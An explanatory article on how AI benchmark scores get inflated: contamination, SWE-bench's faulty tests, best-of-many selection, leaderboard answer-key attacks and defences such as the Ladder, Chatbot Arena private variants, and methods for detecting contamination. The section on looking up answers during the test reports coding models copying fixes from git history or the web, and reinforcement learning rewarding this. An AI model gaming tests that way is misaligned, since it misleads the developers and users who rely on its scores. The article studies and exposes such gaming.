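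### Rewordings, translations and discussions

Developers who want to keep a test out of their training data usually search for long runs of identical words. Wang and colleagues, for instance, removed clean examples that shared 13 words in a row with their benchmarks. A reworded or translated question gets past such a filter. It may come from a teacher's worksheet, or from a developer who had another model rewrite the test to get past the filter. Since the wording differs, the model has to learn a link between the question's content and the answer, which should help it with the original and other versions of that question, though it learns nothing about other questions.

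There is little direct evidence of how much such training raises scores. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o reword 100 questions from MMLU, a public test, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Models that relied partly on remembering the original wording would show such a fall. But 100 questions is a small sample, and the rewording may have made some of them harder or less clear. GPT-4o's own score rose by 8.9 points, perhaps because it had written the new versions. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29% on the originals, barely better than guessing among four options, which looks more like a measurement error than a lack of knowledge.

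Articles about solutions are harder still to filter out, because they may never mention the test. For example, a blog post might explain the trick behind an olympiad problem, or a software project's release notes might list the changes in a new version. Such texts can end up in the training data without anyone cheating, and most developers would want them there. They give the model a key idea or a missing detail. The model still needs some ability to turn this into a full answer, but on a hard question, finding the key idea may be most of the difficulty.

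### New tasks of the same kind

Developers can also train a model on thousands of new tasks that resemble the test's, without using the test's own tasks. They can generate these with software, as researchers do with matrix puzzles, or ask a language model for variations on existing problems. Often they do this to teach the model a useful skill, with no particular test in mind. They can also train on such tasks unintentionally, when a test's format becomes popular and many imitations appear on the web.

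With enough examples, this is dense sampling, as in Chollet's lookup table. In the formula, $m$ is zero and the true accuracy $a$ has risen, but perhaps only on the familiar kind of question.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that there is no sharp line between memorising and dense sampling. They gave four models that were already good at reasoning a final round of training that used only half of the questions from each benchmark, with worked solutions. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. The researchers also measured two of the models' confidence in their responses, meaning how much probability they gave to the words they produced. It had risen about as much on the unseen half of the questions as on the half used for training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned ways of reasoning that carry over to similar questions, instead of memorising particular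 solutions. This is plausible, but a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and the published average scores do not separate the two halves.

The same uncertainty applies to the model they trained on 1.2 million "clean" examples, meaning examples whose wording did not overlap with the test's. These examples are still mathematics, science and programming problems with worked solutions, so they closely resemble the benchmarks. The model's score rose from 21.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems have a very consistent style. This rise could come from better reasoning in general or from dense practice at competition problems. Finding out which would require testing the model on kinds of problems missing from the training examples, rather than on more competition problems.

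### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, was for years the standard test of whether a model could do a programmer's work. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects whose code is on GitHub, a public website where users report bugs and programmers propose corrections. Each task is based on a bug report, called an *issue*, that somebody has already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the correction, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should still pass, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

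Everything a model needs to cheat is public, including the original fix, known as the *gold patch*. In August 2024 OpenAI published a cleaner version of SWE-bench, called SWE-bench Verified. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it because of faulty tests and contamination. The best published result was then 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

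To find the faulty tests, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail of the original solution that the issue never mentioned. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch fails if its author chose another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs.

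The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a good model struggled with them, and amounts to about 82 of the full 500 tasks. A programmer who followed every description perfectly but never guessed an unstated requirement would therefore score around 84%. The best models were already close to that limit, so any further rise would have to come largely from tasks that no one could be expected to solve from the description.

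Contamination makes those tasks solvable. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, then implemented it. This matches Django's release notes, so the model could have learned about the parameter from these public notes without training on the benchmark.

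OpenAI then checked for memorised tasks more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task, and had it question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. A separate model judged how much of each response was new information about the task, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced gold patches or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks.

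The published examples leave little doubt that the models had trained on this material, but they are weaker evidence that their scores were inflated:

- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of an issue about logging in to Django, produced the right file, function and condition. OpenAI calls its patch exact, but GPT-5.2 put the new check in a different place. The original first looks for the username under an alternative name, and GPT-5.2's version gives up before doing so, which could lock out users of a site that identifies them by email address.
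- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy package Astropy. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the public code beforehand, and a model taking the test would have had them in front of it. Claude's response shows that it remembered Astropy's code, but the question had already told it what the correction was about.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, recited the issue and the gold patch, including a new pattern for valid usernames. This is the most impressive feat of memory of the three. But the issue, as Gemini recited it, already spells out the pattern, so remembering the patch would hardly have helped.

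The 31 almost impossible tasks are better evidence of inflation. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 needed outside knowledge to solve all of them, they alone raised its score by about six points. OpenAI does not say what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so its findings can't be used to calculate a corrected score. Epoch AI, which tracks results independently, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

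OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from both public and private projects. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could recite a complete gold patch. The recommendation lasted five months (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI withdrew it in July 2026 because of faulty tasks, not contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter picked out 286 for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

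The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, that score and the share of broken tasks add up to 107.7%, so at least 7.7% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the best model passed. It could have passed some of them without cheating, because their tests were too lenient and let incomplete patches through. But the research agents found that fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark, so the model must also have passed some tasks that were broken in other ways, by a lucky guess, from memory or by finding the answer.

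Ganhotra complains that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, which would have let others recalculate scores on the sound ones. He also points out that developers already acknowledge the contamination in notes to their announcements. OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 included a note about "evidence of memorization" on its SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote about Verified and Pro. A revised benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), followed in October, and its title describes it as cleaner and harder to game.

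### Looking up the answer during the test

A model that can run commands may be able to find a public answer during the test, even if it has not memorised it. Programmers use a program called Git to keep a project's history together with its code. Several coding benchmarks gave models a copy of the project whose history included changes made after the task's starting point, including the correction the models were supposed to write. A model with internet access can also find the correction on GitHub.

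Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how much this raises scores. He had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The model had found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Jain then reran the test with the history removed and internet access limited to downloading software packages, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Because he restricted both sources at once, the 14-point drop can't be attributed to the loss of internet access alone, as news reports have done. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a programming tool and trains models for it. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model, Composer 2.5, lost more points than any other, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%.

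The auditor found that 63% of Claude's successes, or about 55% of all tasks, relied on a retrieved correction. The score fell by much less than 55 percentage points because the model could fix most of these bugs by itself. With $m = 0.55$ and $a = 0.73$, the formula for memorised questions predicts a score of 88%, close to the 87.1% that Jain measured.

Other results vary widely. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post about a repaired version of the benchmark, reports that blocking such lookups lowered the score of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 by more than 21 points. Jain found a difference of less than one point for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Yet according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found that about a quarter of that model's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from copying the fix from the project's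 history. Copying doesn't raise the score when the model could have solved the task anyway, but that seems unlikely to be true of every case. The instructions probably matter too, since Jain noticed more attempts to find the answer when he told models to keep working without stopping.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to look up solutions, because it rewards whatever passes the tests. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that a model in training jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The model had been finding the corrections in the project history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports the same behaviour in training and on SWE-bench Verified, along with a variant in which the model copied working code from a leftover duplicate of the project.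 Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the official versions of all four benchmarks the company used for coding agents allowed some form of lookup.

Anyone with the log of a test can see any lookups among the commands the model ran. Organisers can also remove the history and cut off the web, as Poolside and the maintainers of SWE-bench have begun to do. These measures don't affect what a model remembers from training, so even the 73.0% that Claude Opus 4.8 scored in Jain's stricter test may include some corrections it already knew.

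## Picking the best of many attempts on the same test

A developer can raise a score without training on the test's questions or looking up any answers. It is enough to take the test many times and publish the best result. Suppose a test has 500 items, and a model can answer 60% of all items of that kind. Its score will rarely be exactly 60%, because the 500 items may happen to suit it well or badly. The typical size of this error, the *standard error*, is

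$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. Now suppose the developer trains 27 variants of the model, all equally good, and that their scores are independent draws. Some will be lucky, and the luckiest can expect to score about 64.4%. On new items it would get 60%, like the other 26.

Variants of one model are not independent, though. They tend to fail the same questions, so when the items happen to be easy, all the scores go up together, which does nothing to separate the best variant from the rest. If $a$ is the true accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between the variants' errors, and $m_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve (2.0 for 27 draws), the best score is on average about

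$$a + m_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Variants tried | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 60.6% |
| 10 | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| 27 | 64.4% | 62.2% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 62.7% |
| 1,000 | 67.1% | 63.6% |

The first few extra attempts add the most. A correlation of 0.75 between variants halves the gain, and there is no gain if all the variants give identical answers.

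Real variants also differ in ability, so the one with the best score is probably better than average. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, equal to the standard error of their scores. With independent errors, the best of 27 would score about 66.2% but have a true accuracy of about 63.1%, so only half of its 6.2-point lead over the average would be real. Choosing that variant is sensible, but publishing the score used to choose it is a mistake.

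### Working out the answers from the scores

Each returned score also reveals a little about the hidden answers. On a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, a participant can submit a list of guesses, change one of them and submit again. Whether the score rises or falls shows which guess was right. Repeating this for every question reveals the entire answer key in about 500 submissions. This is the crudest form of *adaptive overfitting*, which means fitting a system to a fixed test by using repeated scores on it, without seeing the answers.

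Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, the competition platform. Kaggle gives participants the test items but keeps the answers. It uses some of the items for a public leaderboard during the competition and the rest for the final ranking. The attacker needs no model:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%. Each agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance.
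3. For each item, take a majority vote among those lists, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt simulated a test with 12,000 items, 4,000 of them used for the public leaderboard. The best of 1,000 random lists of answers would score about 52.6% on the leaderboard, but a majority vote of the lists that scored above 50% would score about 61%, because it combines what those lists have in common. On the other 8,000 items, the majority vote would still score 50%. With $k$ submissions and $n$ items, picking the best list inflates the score by roughly $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, while the majority vote inflates it by roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows far faster with $k$. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores, but it rounded to five decimal places, which was much too fine to stop this.

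### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, works by publishing less. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
2. If this is lower than the participant's published best by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best.
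3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

If the published best error rate is 40% and the next submission's is 39.4%, the participant sees 40% again. If the submission's rate is 38.7%, they see 39%. The error rate can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, so the participant gets few informative answers however many lists they submit.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the published figure stays close to the true error rate of the best submission so far. The gap is at most a constant times

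$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

and this holds however cleverly participants use the earlier scores. As a practical promise it is weak for small tests. Even if the constant were 1, the formula would allow an error of 27 points for 27 submissions to a 500-item test. The rule did much better than that in the simulated attack, where its scores stayed about as accurate as one could expect from the best of many random lists.

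The drawback is that participants never see the score of a submission that fails to improve by a full step, so they can't tell a small real gain from a loss. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically, based on how much the new submission's item-by-item errors differ from those of the previous best. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings barely changed.

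The Ladder does not prevent gains from ordinary luck. Blum and Hardt prove that no publishing rule can guarantee an error smaller than roughly $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if participants fix all their submissions in advance. The ordinary gain from picking the best of many attempts is the same size. With a step of two points, the organiser in the first example would still often publish 64% for the best of the 27 variants. Extra accounts also weaken the rule. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting when the test is small.

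*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes Thresholdout, a *reusable holdout* procedure designed for the more general problem of an analyst who wants to ask many questions about the same data. It needs a training set that the analyst can see and a holdout set from the same source that only the organiser can see.

1. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and the organiser computes it on both sets.
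2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, which the organiser blurs with random noise, the analyst receives the training-set value. All this reveals about the holdout set is that it roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the analyst receives the holdout value with noise added, and the organiser deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering.

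The noise hides the influence of any single holdout item, so the answers reveal little about particular items. This guarantees that every answer is probably close to the true value for the whole population, even when each question depends on earlier answers. Only questions that expose overfitting, where the two sets disagree, count toward the limit on questions, which *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts at roughly the square of the number of holdout items.

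The drawbacks are noisy answers and a test that eventually expires. Language models are also harder to test this way because the training set has to match the test, and developers train mostly on web text that looks nothing like it. An organiser would have to publish a practice set from the same source as the hidden one. A model that had memorised the practice set would then use up the budget quickly, since its scores on the two sets would keep differing.

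### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

The theory describes the worst that participants could do. Image recognition was a good field for checking what they actually do, because researchers had tuned models on the same few test sets for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht and colleagues, described earlier, reported that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on new ImageNet images but the models' ranking held. On a new version of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, it fell by 3 to 15 points.

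The size of those drops doesn't show whether the models had overfitted, since the new images might be harder. Comparing models is more informative. Suppose two models score 70% and 75% on the old test. If part of the five-point lead came from fitting that test, the lead should shrink on the new one. Recht and colleagues found that leads grew. An earlier version of the study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also found that the best models had a larger advantage on new images. Years of reusing the same tests had therefore not produced false progress.

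For over a hundred Kaggle competitions, Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the public leaderboard with scores on the private items kept for the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) notes. The 200-team photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt examined fits this pattern. Its leading submissions scored slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, a difference that chance could explain.

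Several things could explain such mild results. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than the last are effectively following the Ladder by choice. They also noticed that the best submissions in the photo contest failed on much the same items. When models share errors, their scores differ less by luck, so picking the highest score inflates the result less. According to theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, a test with many possible answers per item is harder to overfit, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of only 0.2 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally accurate and independent variants would gain only 0.6 points from luck.

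Language-model benchmarks are often much smaller. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems. By the same calculation, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of 9 points, and the best of 27 independent variants would score in the high seventies. Kaggle's participants also knew that a separate set of items would decide the prizes, so they had a reason not to trust the public leaderboard too much. A developer who tunes a model on a public benchmark and then announces its score on that benchmark faces no second test.

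The optimistic findings may not apply to automated search either. Developers often let a program try many training settings and keep whichever scores best on a validation set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* looked for searches whose final setting did worse on new data than one tried earlier. This happened in about 40% of runs, though in many cases the difference was slight.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

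Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, has no fixed list of questions. As Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, explains, visitors type a prompt, receive responses from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. The organisers, who have traded as LMArena and now as Arena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

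$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The published score is a logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. New prompts arrive daily, which protects the Arena from most contamination. But votes are noisy, so anyone who can test several models and withhold the lower scores can get an inflated score by luck.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies were picking the best of many attempts. The researchers analysed two million votes on 243 models and, between January and March 2025, identified the companies behind many of the anonymous entries. Shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants. These companies received the results privately and did not have to publish them.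 The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

The size of the gain from this practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation in two ways that cannot both be right: about 100 points from 10 variants, and about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain depends entirely on a variance the researchers picked arbitrarily, and estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. A model with 3,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 such models would gain about 14.

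An 11-point lead means winning fewer than 52 votes in 100, but models on the leaderboard have such close scores that 11 points can change their ranks. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company free to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places from that noise.

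LMArena's better argument is that votes cast after a model's release reduce the bias. Nobody selected the model for its luck with those votes, so the bias shrinks as they accumulate. If a score combines 3,000 votes from before the selection with 3,000 new ones, half the bias remains, and with 27,000 new ones, a tenth remains. The bias doesn't shrink on a fixed benchmark, because the same 500 questions will give the same lucky score next year.

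The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

### Tuning a model to voters' tastes

LMArena adds that any larger gain must come from a real improvement in the model. However, fresh votes can confirm only that Arena users prefer the model. A company that tries 27 styles of answer will learn which style these voters like, and the next voters will probably like it too. New votes won't remove this gain, because it doesn't come from luck. The Decoder quotes the organisers' view that helping models suit "millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". That is reasonable if readers treat the score as a measure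 of popularity, but many treat it as a ranking of general ability.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer can gain by training on the Arena's data. They fine-tuned a small model three times on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena conversations. GPT-4o then judged each version against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that the organisers had selected from the Arena.

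| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a machine judge, so the experiment does not measure performance on the live leaderboard. Still, training on old Arena conversations would probably help there too, since prompts recur. Cohere's models received 7.3% of their December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January.

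The Llama 4 episode of April 2025 combined both practices. Meta advertised the Arena score of a model labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena published over 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental".

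Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that when LMArena scored the public version, it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Luck in choosing among 27 variants adds perhaps 10 or 20 points, which is unlikely to explain such a fall. The change of style is a better explanation. Meta has not published the scores of its private variants, so nobody outside the company can work out how much each practice contributed.

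### What the Arena changed

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under the rule it adopted in September 2025, the score of any model that people voted on anonymously before its release is "preliminary" until the model has "enough" fresh votes, without saying how many (LMArena, 2025). LMArena also began to publish a list of retired models, and it now shows a range of possible ranks beside each rank, so readers can see when the order of two models is uncertain.

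By April 2026, Arena also required developers who wanted a leaderboard score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one they would release (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). If the two turned out to differ, Arena would remove the model until it could retest it. The policy still let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which is an easy way to change its style. The version in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes the sentence allowing this.

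Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger measures, a ban on withdrawing scores and a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time. The October 2026 policy contains neither. Developers may test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena still reports those results to them privately. Arena could also remove the selection bias by counting only votes cast after release. It is able to filter votes by date, since its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after 1 July. The changelog gives no reason for the recalculation.

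None of these rules prevents a company from tuning the model it releases to suit the Arena's voters, and Arena now sells information that could help companies do this. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's revenue has reached an annual rate of $100 million, from a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users.

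## How to check whether a reported score is inflated

Readers of a published score usually can't see what the model trained on or how many attempts its developer discarded, but six checks can still give evidence of inflation. Most need only the model's answers, but some need the training data or the *probability* the model gives each possible next word. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), most commercial models return only text.

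| Check | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Training data, or a web search as a substitute | The wording was available to the developer | Reworded and translated items |
| Completing masked items | Answers | The model probably remembers the wording | The model may know the answer but not the wording |
| Preferred item order | Probabilities | The model trained on the published file | Training on shuffled or reworded items |
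| Scores before and after the training cutoff | Answers, and items with dates | The model does better on older items | Memory that this style of question does not bring out |
| Altered items | Answers | The score depends on the original form of the items | Training on many versions of each item |
| Newly written equivalent test | Answers, and new items | The public score overstates performance on such items | Dense practice on this kind of item |

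### Text overlap

The simplest check is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Outsiders can do this for the few models whose developers publish their data, such as Pythia and OLMo 2. For other models, they can only search the web to see which questions a scraping program could have collected.

Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They searched for the first 150 characters of each question and flagged it if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. They also estimate that contamination adds 5.4 points to accuracy in science and technical subjects, but they got this figure by multiplying the accuracy by the flagged share and by a constant of 0.4, not by measuring it. A flagged question was on the web, but a particular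 model may not have trained on it or may not remember it.

Such a search misses reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on rephrased items brought a fairly small model up to GPT-4's level. A second language model can compare meanings instead of words, but *EvalSafetyGap* notes that this is expensive, depends on the quality of the second model and still requires the training data.

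### Completing masked items and answer options

Deng and colleagues devised a check that needs only the model's answers. The tester hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, tells the model which option is right, and asks it for the hidden text. A model that has never seen the question has little basis for guessing which wrong answer the writer chose, so reproducing it suggests that the model has seen the question before. In a variant, the tester hides one word of the question instead.

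When Reddy M and Karmakar tried both on six models, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases and the hidden word in 47.4%. The researchers flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, but that is not enough to support their conclusion that the models had memorised most of them. They compared the hidden-word results with the chance of picking the right word at random, but a language model can fill many gaps from context, just as a person can complete "water boils at 100 degrees ___" without having seen the sentence. The 72.5% also includes cases where the model produced only half the words of a hidden option, which it can do without memorisation because options for the same question often share words.

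DeepSeek-R1's results look like a scoring fault. It produced a partial match for 76.6% of the hidden options, but no exact matches and no correct hidden words. The researchers interpret this as a "distributed" kind of memory, but a scoring program that could not find the final answer in the model's long reasoning would produce the same pattern.

Reproducing a question's wrong options word for word is better evidence that a model memorized the question, especially if the tester also runs the check on questions written after the model's training. The model can only succeed on those by guessing, so only a higher success rate on the public questions suggests memorization. A model that fails the check may still have learned the right answer from a source that did not list the wrong ones.

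### Item order and other tests that use probabilities

In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed testing whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in other orders. Organisers usually publish the items in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never trained on the published file should not assign that order a higher probability.

1. The tester gives the model the items $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in the published order and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to them, $\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$.
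2. The tester repeats this for $k$ random orders of the same items.
3. If $b$ of the random orders score at least as high as the published one, the chance of so good a result for a model with no preference is at most $(b+1)/(k+1)$.

If the published order is compared with 99 random orders, it would come first by luck only once in a hundred tests. Unlike most other detectors, this method doesn't need a set of comparison items that the model has certainly not seen. It only works if the published order is arbitrary, so it can't be used on a benchmark sorted by date or difficulty. It also doesn't detect training on benchmark items if the developer shuffled them first, as developers commonly do in fine-tuning.

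Other detectors compare the probabilities a model assigns to different texts. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them on 25 models. *LLM Dataset Inference* measures several signs that an item was in the training data, such as how well the model predicts its words. It then tests whether the suspect items, as a group, show these signs more strongly than unseen items from the same source. When no unseen items exist, *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* uses another model to write the comparison items. *CoDeC* tests how well the model predicts an item after being shown others from the same benchmark. These examples usually improve its predictions, so if they often make them worse, the model was probably trained on the benchmark.

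Overall, the detectors gave the correct result in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%. In one experiment, Zarzecki and colleagues used text known to be in or out of the training data of the Pythia models, limited to 2,000 documents per source, about as much as a benchmark provides. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, CoDeC in 16, because it flagged everything, and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. Even LLM Dataset Inference can raise a false alarm, because it needs unseen items that match the suspect ones, and two parts of the same benchmark can differ too much.

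### Scores before and after the training cutoff

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which no new text entered its training data. If the test items have dates, a tester can compare the model's accuracy on items from before and after the cutoff. A drop could mean that the model memorized older items, but the newer items may also be harder. Testing models with different cutoffs helps to distinguish these explanations, because a change in difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop at each model's own cutoff.

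A score may still be inflated even if accuracy doesn't drop after the model's training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) made two sets of questions from the same scientific papers. When they removed words from the text and asked models to fill the gaps, accuracy fell after the cutoff. When a language model wrote the questions, none of the eight leading models they tested showed a drop, over papers from 26 months. They also had a language model reword problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which earlier work had found a clear drop. The rewording removed that drop, although the solutions were the same.

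*Test of Time* also traced which training documents had most influenced the answers. The source paper ranked among the most influential for the fill-in questions, but much lower for the model-written ones. A model could therefore have trained on the source and still show a flat result on model-written questions. Memorised text might also help less once the wording changes, in which case rewriting the questions would remove some of the inflation as well as the evidence of it.

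### Altered items

Testers can also reword questions, change their names and numbers, or add irrelevant sentences. Accuracy should stay about the same if the model solves the problems, and fall if it has memorized the originals.

Reddy M and Karmakar also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions to refer to their subjects indirectly, as one might write "the first American president" instead of "Washington". Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. For Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B it fell by 14.6 points. But their breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points, not 7.0, for the same questions and models, and they do not explain the difference.

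Even a reliable drop has three possible explanations. The first is that the model memorized the original items. The second is that the altered items are harder. If "the first American president" replaces a name, the reader has to work out who is meant before starting on the question. New numbers can make the arithmetic more difficult, and careless rewording can make a question ambiguous. The third is brittleness, where changes that should not matter cause the model to make mistakes even if it has never seen the original. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* lists several studies in which paraphrases or new names shifted scores drastically, and treats this as a separate problem from contamination.

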